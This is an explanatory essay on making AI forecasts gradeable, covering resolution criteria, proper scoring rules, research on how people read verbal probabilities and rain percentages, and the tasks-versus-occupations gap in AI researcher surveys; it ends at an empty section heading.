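# How forecast wording is interpreted, and how to make AI predictions gradeable

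## What a forecast must state before it can be graded

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, or what people will do with them, by some later date. Heads of laboratories make them in interviews, researchers in surveys, and hobbyists and professionals on websites that score them. Most reach the public as a sentence or two. When the date arrives, people may agree about what has happened and still disagree about whether the forecaster was right, because one reader took the forecast to be about a machine in a laboratory and another took it to be about products on sale or jobs lost.

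To grade a forecast, someone has to decide how it turned out, a decision forecasters call the resolution. The resolution criteria are the written rule for making that decision, and they state which observations would make the forecast true or false and by what date. Many confident predictions have almost no gradeable content, meaning content that a later observer could score without asking the author what they meant.

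Someone might casually say, "AI could do the work of a lawyer within a few years." A grader would need to know six things about this forecast.

| What the grader needs | What the remark leaves open |
|---|---|
| The event | Whether someone could build such a system, whether one is in use, or whether lawyers have lost work to it |
| The population | Which lawyers, in which country, and whether all of their tasks count or only the paperwork |
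| The measure | A bar examination, a blind comparison of documents, hours billed, employment figures |
| The deadline | Two years or seven, and counted from what day |
| The probability | Anything that "could" might mean |
| Who decides | The speaker, a judge both sides trust, a statistical office |

Most of the ambiguity is in the event. The remark may mean that a system could do the work if a capable developer chose to build it (feasibility), that such a system is in real use outside the laboratory (deployment), or that a certain share of law firms or clients use one (adoption). Years can pass between a demonstration and ordinary use, so on the same day one careful reader can mark the remark true and another false.

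### Vague odds and vague events

Vagueness gets into a forecast at two separate places, and the cure for one does nothing for the other.

A verbal probability is a word such as "likely" or "could" used in place of a number. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) draw on earlier experiments with probability words in *Forecasting Tournaments*, an account of competitions in which people forecast political events for a score. They point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. A forecaster who said "might" can therefore claim afterwards to have expected the event or to have doubted it, which stating a number would prevent.

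A forecast can include a probability and a date and still describe the event too vaguely to be graded. Take "There is a 70 percent chance that AI will do the work of a lawyer by the end of 2030." Nobody could say what would have to be true on the last day of 2030 for this to have happened. Replacing a loose idea like this one with something an observer can check, which forecasters call operationalisation, is harder than it looks.

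A forecast can be hard to grade even when the people making it try to be exact. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. The bet specified a date, a place of sale and a price ceiling, but Gil recounts in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that it was still unclear as the deadline approached. "Regularly" could mean in the weeks leading up to the deadline or during any stretch before it. A test kitchen had offered cultured meat, at first for free, and it was unclear whether that counted as selling or whether the kitchen counted as a restaurant. An arbiter had to settle the bet and was not certain of having called it correctly.

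Tetlock and his co-authors describe two excuses that forecasters make when a prediction seems to have failed: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. "Within a few years" leaves the second excuse available indefinitely, so a forecast should give a calendar date. It should also describe the event precisely enough that a near miss clearly doesn't count.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty, ran into this problem decades before anyone scored AI predictions. They interview experts and turn their beliefs into probabilities, and the interview goes wrong if the expert and the analyst have different quantities in mind. Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, of Stanford Research Institute, offered a check for this mismatch in a 1972 conference paper. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël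 von Holstein, 1975) is the journal version, and Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint the conference text in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

The check is to imagine a clairvoyant who sees the future perfectly but doesn't know what the questioner had in mind. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it with a single number "without requesting clarification". In the paper's example, a question about the price of wheat in 1974 fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what kind of wheat, how much of it, on what date, at which exchange, and whether the questioner meant the buying or the selling price. A question about the closing price of durum wheat on June 30, 1975 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange passes.

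The clairvoyant can see every law office, court filing and payroll in 2030, but would still have to ask whether the lawyer forecast means that a system can write the brief or that firms have stopped paying people to write it. More knowledge about AI would not help, because the missing information is what the questioner meant. A probability can express uncertainty about the world but not uncertainty about the question, and the test is useful because it separates the two.

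A forecast can pass the test and still be impossible to grade, because a human grader, unlike a clairvoyant, needs a data source. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions, screen them for ambiguity and later resolve them. A human forecaster checked 100 of the resolutions and found three questions that called for annulment, which means declaring a question void because nobody can apply its wording to what happened. All three lacked the necessary data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one figure, and in the other two cases the sources that the question allowed did not publish the figure. The same study puts the historical annulment rate at Metaculus, a large forecasting website with human-written questions, at about 8 percent.

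A question can be clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer at once and still resolve in a way that doesn't tell people what they wanted to know. Gil describes a prediction market on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The rules named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. The launch took place, but the department declined to comment on the airspace, citing national security, so the market resolved "no". A trusted arbiter with discretion could have followed the spirit of the question, but forecasters would then have had to guess what the arbiter would think.

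Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a broader form of this difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that pass the clairvoyance test tend to be about small things, such as Spanish bond yields, while policymakers care about large ones, such as whether the eurozone will hold together. The trade-off is severe for AI forecasts. A forecast of a score on a named test by a named date is easy to resolve, but the score may reveal little about AI's effect on lawyers.

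### Two ways to score a probability

Suppose now that the event is clear and the forecaster has given a number. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The most common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared error of the forecast probability, so lower is better. Complete confidence in the right answer scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the formula but added up the squared errors over every category, including both "rain" and "no rain". That version runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the score on a yes-or-no question, so scores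 from different publications are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, here as a penalty, so that lower is again better:

Logarithmic score = −ln *p* if the event happened, −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

Brier worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather. Under a bad rule, they can improve their scores by doing so. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 percent chance, and the penalty is the absolute difference between *p* and *o*. A forecast of 70 percent has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast of 100 percent has an average penalty of only 0.30, so the forecaster scores better by exaggerating.

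Squaring the distance fixes this. If the forecaster believes the probability is *b* and says *p*, the expected Brier score is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster says. The squared term before it is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *b*. A forecaster who believes 70 percent now receives an average penalty of 0.21 for saying 70 percent and 0.30 for saying 100 percent. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −*b* ln *p* − (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *p*), which is also smallest at *p* = *b*, the only point where its slope is zero. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property "proper".

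The Brier and logarithmic scores treat extreme confidence differently. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who said 95 percent and was wrong gets a penalty of 0.90, and one who said 100 percent gets 1, which is only slightly worse. Under the logarithmic score, the penalties are 3.0 and infinity. Tetlock compares harsher rules of this kind to capital punishment for anyone who says 100 percent and is wrong, whereas a forecaster who said 95 percent can recover with effort. He thinks the choice of rule depends on how much an organisation wants to discourage overconfidence, and that there is probably no single right answer.

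Besides scoring forecasts, one can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance occur. Brier published an early calibration check of 85 rain forecasts. It rained about half the time when the forecasters had given rain a chance of 80 percent or more. They could plainly tell when rain was more likely, since it rained much less often after their low forecasts, but their probabilities needed adjusting.

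Good calibration alone is a modest achievement. Tetlock remarks that someone who only ever says 60 percent and 40 percent may be perfectly calibrated but not very interesting. The other skill, discrimination, means giving much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. In an example from Brier's paper, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have matched that frequency exactly and scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. The actual forecasts, which varied with the occasion, scored 0.19.

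### One forecast under two readings

All of this assumes that *o* is known, but a forecast's wording can leave it unclear. The forecaster in the earlier example gave a 70 percent chance that AI would do the work of a lawyer by the end of 2030. By then, experienced lawyers might rate a system's contracts and briefs as highly as those of practising colleagues in blind comparisons, while law firms still employ people for most of that work.

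Under reading A, the forecast was about feasibility and the event happened, so the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is good. Under reading B, the forecast was about adoption and the event did not happen, so the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, about twice the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would get. The scores for two other forecasters, one more cautious and one bolder, are below.

| Stated probability | Brier score, reading A | Brier score, reading B | Logarithmic score, reading A | Logarithmic score, reading B |
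|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 70 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The ranking reverses between the two columns, with the boldest forecaster first under reading A and the most cautious first under reading B. The events and the forecasters' judgements are the same in both.

The difference of 0.40 for the middle forecaster is also very large compared with the differences that skill produces. Bosse and his co-authors scored several AI models on their questions. Of the three they single out, Gemini 3 Pro did best with an average of 0.134, followed by GPT-5 at 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.179, a range of 0.045. Averages move less than individual scores, so it is fairer to compare that range with the effect of a grader's reading on an average. If one question in nine had a 70 percent forecast and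 switched from "happened" to "did not happen" because the grader took the other reading, the average would rise by about 0.044, roughly the gap between the best and worst of those three models.

An unclear event also makes the probability hard to interpret, even before anyone grades the forecast. A forecaster might give the event a 90 percent chance under reading A and a 20 percent chance under reading B, and think the judge is equally likely to adopt either. The forecaster should then report 55 percent, the average of the two. Readers could not recover either belief from that figure, and a colleague with the same views about AI but a different guess about the judge would report a different one.

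### Why many forecasts have to be scored together

Even when the event is clearly defined, one outcome is usually weak evidence about how good a forecaster is. Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance also gives it a 30 percent chance of not happening. If it doesn't happen, a rival who said 60 percent had given that outcome a 40 percent chance, so the result favours the rival by only four to three. One outcome can be much stronger evidence when the forecast was close to 0 or 100 percent. If an event doesn't happen, that is strong evidence against a forecaster who said 99 percent, and it proves a forecast of 100 percent wrong.

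Bosse and his co-authors point out that a probability describes a spread of possible outcomes, but we observe only one of them. Telling a good 70 percent forecast from a poor 60 percent one therefore takes many questions. E. C. Capen, in a 1976 article for petroleum engineers that Howard and Matheson reprint, suggested practising on statements about the near future and counting the results. Of twenty statements given a 70 percent chance of being right, fourteen should turn out right. A forecaster whose 70 percent is accurate will still get ten or fewer right 4.8 percent of the time, so even ten out of twenty is only just suspicious. Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. If events a forecaster puts at 70 percent actually happen 60 percent of the time, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 140 separate questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

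The forecasts need to be separate. Tetlock and his co-authors describe a tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence community, that used more than 200 questions on subjects as different as oil prices and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Twenty forecasts about AI in law, medicine, accounting and other fields may all depend on whether the same few models keep improving. If they do, they provide much less information than twenty unrelated forecasts.

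Grading a long list of questions does not solve the problem of differing interpretations either. Luck tends to average out over many outcomes, but a grader's habit of interpretation pushes scores the same way each time. On every question, a grader who always reads "AI will do X" as a claim about feasibility will raise the scores of people who expect rapid progress, and one who always reads it as a claim about adoption will lower them.

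## How readers understand "likely" and "a 30 percent chance of rain"

Most of the evidence on how people read forecasts comes from intelligence reports, climate science and weather forecasting rather than AI. Researchers have asked readers to put a number on a word such as "likely", or to explain what a number refers to. The answers vary much more than forecasters seem to have expected.

### A "serious possibility" of invasion

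In March 1951, American intelligence agencies assessed whether the Soviet Union and its allies would invade Yugoslavia and concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw such estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds "serious possibility" meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

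Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent. This troubled him more than the official's reaction, because the members had worked on the text together and thought they agreed.

There was no invasion in 1951. Although they had all approved the same sentence, the board member who had 20 percent in mind would get a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.04, Kent would get 0.42, and the member who had 80 percent in mind would get 0.64.

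Kent's remedy was a chart with five grades. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, "probable" 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" 30 and "almost certainly not" 7, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. He dropped an earlier draft with eleven phrases because the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions, and readers would not have noticed them. He wanted to keep "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible and to which nobody could assign odds, and to ban modifiers such as "serious".

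Kent lists "could" as a synonym for "possible", but points out in a footnote that it can also describe a capability, as when an analyst writes that the Soviets could develop a certain radar although there is no evidence that they are doing so. "AI could do the work of a lawyer" has the same two meanings. If the speaker means only that such a system is feasible, a listener may still take the sentence as a claim about how likely someone is to build one.

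The chart never became official. Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully he wrote. Other specialists had their own scales. Interpreters of aerial photographs used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain". *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

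### The climate panel's printed definitions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes a scale like Kent's. Its reports define "very likely" as above 90 percent and "likely" as above 66 percent, with matching definitions for "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret the words that way.

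The study included 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60 percent of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and gave a best estimate of the probability each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the panel's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the panel's.

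| Term | Panel's definition | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90 percent | 86 percent | 90 percent |
| Likely | Above 66 percent | 67 percent | 70 percent |
| Unlikely | Below 33 percent | 33 percent | 24 percent |
| Very unlikely | Below 10 percent | 33 percent | 17 percent |

Readers took the strong terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than intended. When the sentence included no numbers, the typical reader didn't distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70 percent in a sentence about past temperatures, which is almost certainly lower than was meant. Some of the negative sentences were awkward because the experimenters had replaced "likely" with "unlikely" and added "not" to keep the meaning. That probably doesn't explain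 the result, since they found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term.

The table of definitions helped only a little. Among readers who could consult it, 6 percent gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the panel's, compared with 3 percent of readers without it. Printing a numerical range next to the word helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53 to 41 percent.

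Budescu later led a replication, published in 2014, with more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, where he worked, most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent, and only a small minority put it above 90. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. The pattern held in every country, so a quirk of English is unlikely to explain it.

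The panel's scale may be part of the problem, because "likely" covers everything above 66 percent, including the range for "very likely", and a reader could reasonably assume that it stops at 90. The standard that US intelligence agencies use has no such overlaps. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested it on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats: with the numerical range in brackets after the term, with a table they could click through to, with the range shown when they moved the mouse over the term, or with no numbers.

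Wintle and her co-authors measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent and a reader gives 1 to 15, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 percent. The average overlap was 66 percent when the official range appeared in brackets and 32 percent without numbers, and only the brackets made a substantial difference. Readers who saw the brackets may have copied the figures, but report writers would want them to.

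The other formats require the reader to take an extra step, and many people don't bother. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier online survey by Budescu's group in which participants opened the table of definitions only one time in eight. Readers of an AI forecast would probably open a glossary on a separate page no more often.

### Analysts compared with the public

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) ran separate experiments on how the public and specialists who use words like "likely" at work interpret them. For the public, they used answers from the 24-country survey. Only 27 percent of British readers' best estimates matched the climate panel's definitions, even though the readers had access to them.

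The researchers then tested whether better definitions would help. They took the values that American respondents gave for each term on its own and set the boundary between neighbouring terms where a probability fitted both equally well. These definitions matched up to 43 percent of the British and Australian readings. That was an improvement, but even definitions based on ordinary usage missed more than half, because people disagree so much about what the terms mean.

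For the specialists, they derived ranges in a similar way from 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and checked them against 27 British ones.

| Term | US intelligence standard | Canadian analysts' usage | Climate panel's definition | American public's usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95 percent | 80–100 percent | Above 90 percent | 75–100 percent |
| Likely | 55–80 percent | 50–80 percent | Above 66 percent | 40–75 percent |
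| Unlikely | 20–45 percent | 10–40 percent | Below 33 percent | 15–40 percent |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 percent | 0–10 percent | Below 10 percent | 0–15 percent |

The public's range for "likely" extends down to 40 percent partly because that experiment included no term for an even chance. Otherwise, the two groups use the words fairly similarly on average. The analysts seem to agree more with one another, since about three-quarters of the British analysts' values fell within the Canadian ranges. The comparison is rough because the analysts judged the words on their own, while the public judged them in sentences about the climate.

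Professionally trained analysts did not always agree with an official scale, however. The UK's Defence Intelligence organisation defined "probable" as 55 to 70 percent. Only 24 percent of the British analysts' values for "probably" fell in that range, and the average value was 79 percent.

### The case for words

Wintle and her co-authors note that organisations from intelligence agencies to doctors' practices prefer words to numbers, partly because a number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Words also let authors who disagree accept the same wording. Budescu and colleagues think this helps explain why the climate panel chose words, but they suspect that readers' interpretations often differ more than the authors' opinions did.

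Forecasters can use numbers and still show that an estimate is imprecise. Budescu and his co-authors recommend printing a range next to the word and adjusting its width to the evidence. One finding might be "likely (66–85 percent)" and another "likely (80–90 percent)". In their experiment, readers given narrower ranges took the terms to be more precise.

A number can also avoid a problem of tone that Kent admitted his chart could not solve. The chart calls a 30 percent chance of something grave "improbable", and readers may dismiss the danger. They are less likely to do so if they read "about a 30 percent chance".

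In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether the extra detail in numerical forecasts carries information. They took nearly 900,000 forecasts from the intelligence-sponsored tournament that Tetlock and his colleagues describe and rounded them into coarser categories, including those that intelligence analysts are supposed to use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the extra detail did carry information.

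The coarseness of verbal scales seems to do less harm than readers' misunderstanding of the terms. A reader who relies on a different probability from the one the forecaster believes adds the square of the difference to the expected Brier score. If a forecaster believes 80 percent and writes "likely", a reader who knows the US standard and assumes the middle of its range, 67.5 percent, adds 0.016. If a climate report uses "very likely" for 95 percent and a reader takes it to mean 70 percent, the reader adds 0.063, about four times as much. A coarse scale does limited harm among people who all know it, but the experiments suggest that most of the public doesn't know it.

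### Language models as readers

AI systems, such as the one Bosse and his co-authors built, now write and resolve forecasting questions, so it matters how language models interpret these words too. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on statements in which a speaker expressed some degree of certainty, asking how probable the speaker thought the claim was. Most of the models gave numbers similar to people's. But the models' numbers also depended on whether the claim was actually true, much more than people's did, even though the question was only about what the speaker believed. A model with this bias would be a poor judge of what a forecaster had meant by "likely", at least once the outcome was known.

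*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read a model's explanation of its answer tended to overestimate the chance that the answer was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence without making the answers more accurate. The gap between people's confidence and the answers' accuracy shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may behave differently.

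### What there is a 30 percent chance of

A percentage alone does not specify the event it refers to. The US National Weather Service began attaching percentages to its rain forecasts in 1965, and some meteorologists later wanted to drop them because the public didn't seem to understand them. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) noticed that earlier surveys could not show whether people misunderstood the probability or the event, so they wrote a questionnaire that separated the two.

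Seventy-nine people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, filled in the questionnaire. They generally understood the numbers. Ninety percent chose the right meaning for an 80 percent forecast. For a 20 percent forecast, 65 percent were right, and most of the rest chose rain on "exactly" two of ten such occasions, which was wrong only because of the word "exactly".

Readers had much more trouble identifying the event that the probability referred to. Officially, "30 percent" was the chance of measurable rain at any one point in the forecast area, such as the reader's house. 39 percent of readers chose that meaning, while 56 percent thought it was the chance of rain somewhere in the area. The two chances can be very different. If there is a 60 percent chance of rain somewhere in the area, and rain typically covers half the area when it falls, the chance at an average point is 30 percent (0.6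 × 0.5).

Suppose the forecast gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and a shower wets the far side of town but misses the reader's street. The forecast's Brier score is 0.09 if the reader takes it to mean rain on that street, but 0.49 if the reader takes it to mean rain anywhere in town.

Replacing the number with a word did not help. When the forecast was "precipitation is likely today", 28 percent of participants identified the event correctly, slightly fewer than with the number, although the difference was not statistically reliable. Two-thirds of the participants also thought a percentage would be more useful to them than a verbal forecast. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and unrepresentative, but the results gave no support to the idea that numbers were causing the confusion.

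Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in public places in five cities a similar question. Participants chose whether the forecast meant rain in 30 percent of the region, for 30 percent of the time, or on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two-thirds of participants in New York chose it, but only between a fifth and a third did in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan. The most popular answer in the European cities was 30 percent of the time, which would mean that rain was certain. A few people, when asked to explain the forecast in their own words, thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

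The two studies differ on which mistake is common. Hardly anyone in Eugene chose the share of the time or the share of the area. Gigerenzer and his co-authors suggest that this may reflect the difference between students and the general public, or the longer and more careful wording of the most popular options in Eugene. So the exact percentages depend on how the researchers asked. In a later study, the psychologist Susan Joslyn again found widespread confusion. Only about half of people know what a 20 percent chance of rain means, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

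Gigerenzer and his co-authors attribute the misunderstanding to a missing reference class, the set of cases that a percentage is a share of. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients taking Prozac that they had a 30 to 50 percent chance of developing a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their sexual encounters.

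Rain forecasts can confuse specialists too. A Dutch meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that his institute sometimes asked people, including other meteorologists, how they understood the forecasts, and that the confusion was striking. The institute's website had explained the percentages partly as the forecaster's certainty and partly as the number of regions that would get rain.

### Why the event matters more when the subject is AI

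Misreading a rain forecast usually does little harm, because people act on the percentage in much the same way whatever they think it means. In the five-city survey, people who understood the forecast said they would take an umbrella once the chance of rain reached 56 percent, on average, compared with 54 percent for those who chose the time reading and 51 percent for those who chose the region reading.

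Readers have less protection against this kind of mistake with an AI forecast. They could take "There is a 30 percent chance that AI will do the work of lawyers by 2030" to mean that AI will do 30 percent of that work, or that 30 percent of firms will use it, just as Europeans took a 30 percent chance of rain to mean rain for 30 percent of the day. Even readers who understand that the figure is a probability must still decide whether the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, whether it will be deployed, or how widely it will be adopted. A student choosing a career might reasonably act differently on each. Rain forecasts also have an official definition that a confused reader can look up, and people hear a new one every day, whereas most AI forecasts have no such definition and can be checked only once, years later.

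In the earlier lawyer example, the Brier score of a 90 percent forecast changed by 0.8 when the grader read the event differently. The ambiguity of "likely" usually has a smaller effect. Suppose two readers agree on the event, but one takes "likely" to mean 55 percent and the other 80 percent, the two ends of its range in the US standard. The scores they give the forecast differ by 0.16 if the event happens and by 0.34 if it doesn't. A phrase as loose as "serious possibility" can change the score as much as an unclear event can, but a forecaster can remove the ambiguity in the phrase by stating a number.

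The two kinds of vagueness can also affect each other. In the 2009 climate experiment, readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights", a vague phrase, than in one about a specific rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues caution that the sentences differed in other ways, such as how serious the consequences sounded. Still, they advise authors to define an event as precisely as they can before giving it a probability. This applies to specialists as much as to the public, since AI researchers' own forecasts change with how a survey describes the event.

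## Surveys of AI researchers: automating all tasks and automating all occupations

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which polls people who publish at leading AI conferences. The survey asks some of them when machines will be able to do every task, and others when every occupation could be automated. These seem to be nearly the same event, yet researchers asked about occupations have given much later dates in every round. Because the survey assigns the two questions at random, it is also an experiment on how wording affects experts' forecasts.

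### Nearly the same event, decades apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and prints both definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when machines, without help, can do every task better and at lower cost than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people. In both definitions, respondents are told to disregard work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Neither question is therefore about how many people will still have jobs.

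A machine that can do every task in a bookkeeper's job should be able to do the job. Grace and colleagues therefore reason that reaching the tasks milestone either implies that the occupations milestone has already been reached or suggests that it is close. Read literally, the occupations milestone might even be easier to reach, because it requires only that someone could build the machines.

In 2023, the 1,714 researchers asked about tasks gave a 50 percent chance that all tasks could be automated by 2047, while the 774 asked about occupations gave a 50 percent chance that all occupations could be automated by 2116. Researchers in the other survey rounds also gave later dates for occupations than for tasks.

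| Survey | 50 percent chance, all tasks | 50 percent chance, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio about AI Impacts' report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers answered in December 2024, and the report came out in September 2026. The occupations date was 74 years away and the tasks date 18, so the gap between them was below sixty years for the first time. But the gap hasn't narrowed relative to the length of the forecasts. The occupations date was about 4 times as far away as the tasks date, compared with 3.9 times in 2023 and 2.7 times in 2016.

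Only about 10 percent of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, so the dates may not reflect the views of the whole field. This doesn't explain the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations, since both groups of respondents came from the same pool.

Few other factors change the answers as much. The forecast date for the tasks milestone moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues report that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected the tasks milestone 11 years earlier than other researchers did.

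The wording would also change how accurate the researchers' forecasts appeared. The tasks group gave a 50 percent chance by the end of 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, calculates that the occupations group's forecast didn't reach 20 percent until 2051. If machines can do everything both definitions require by the end of 2047, the tasks group gets a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 and the occupations group gets at least 0.64. If machines meet neither definition by then, the tasks group still gets 0.25 and the occupations group gets less than 0.04.

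### Testing the explanations

Grace and her co-authors say they don't know what causes the gap. In the preprint, they suggest several possible causes, and other answers in the survey allow a rough check of each.

Respondents may have taken "automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced people, despite the instruction. The preprint mentions this possibility, based on experience testing the questions. If so, specialists made the same mistake as a newspaper reader who takes "AI can do the job" to mean "the job has gone". But the word "automatable" doesn't seem to push dates far into the future by itself. Among respondents who gave probabilities for set dates, the median chance of full automatability by 2073 was 90 percent for retail sales and 10 percent for all occupations. Most of the delay therefore appears when the question changes from an ordinary job to every job. Thinking about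 adoption could still contribute to that delay, if respondents had in mind professions that would refuse to use the machines.

Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so respondents asked about occupations could allow for a war or a collapse. Adamczewski recalculates the results by the original method and finds that the tasks group gives an 80 percent chance of automation by 2110, while the occupations group gives 50 percent. If fear of a permanent collapse explained this gap, it would have to lower the tasks group's figure by a little under two-fifths. By 2051, however, the tasks group is already above 50 percent and the occupations group is at 20, so the same fear would have to lower the figure by at least three-fifths. A permanent collapse can't remove a larger share of the chance by 2051 than by 2110.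 A long interruption followed by recovery could, but respondents would have to consider one more likely than not by 2051.

Physical work probably explains little of the difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, though respondents may have considered it only when they thought about occupations. The survey asked about 39 individual tasks, and respondents gave a 50 percent chance that a machine could install the wiring in a new home within 17 years. They expected theorems publishable in top mathematics journals to take longer, 22 years. The survey also asked the occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, and the largest category of answers was computer and mathematical work, which includes the respondents' own.

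**Thinking about particular jobs.** Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be automated late. The date for "all occupations" depends entirely on the hardest one to automate, which they had just been asked to think of. People asked about "every task" may not have been thinking of anything as difficult. The answers about single tasks are slight evidence of this. Respondents put a 50 percent chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics 27 years away, slightly later than the 24 years for every task. The two answers aren't strictly inconsistent, because a machine could be better than human mathematicians without solving that problem.

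Material placed before a question can have large effects. The preprint cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Their estimates were far lower when the question included example odds of other rare events, and answers to the different versions differed by a factor of nearly a million.

The warm-up questions look like the best of these explanations, perhaps combined with a belief that an occupation is more than the tasks in it. That belief would be reasonable, since someone who can examine a patient, read a scan and write a prescription still has to decide what to do first and notice when something is wrong, although a strict reader would count those as tasks too. The survey can't show which explanation is right because the two versions differ in several ways at once. A cleaner experiment would give both groups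 the same assumption about science and the same warm-up questions, and change only the final definition.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

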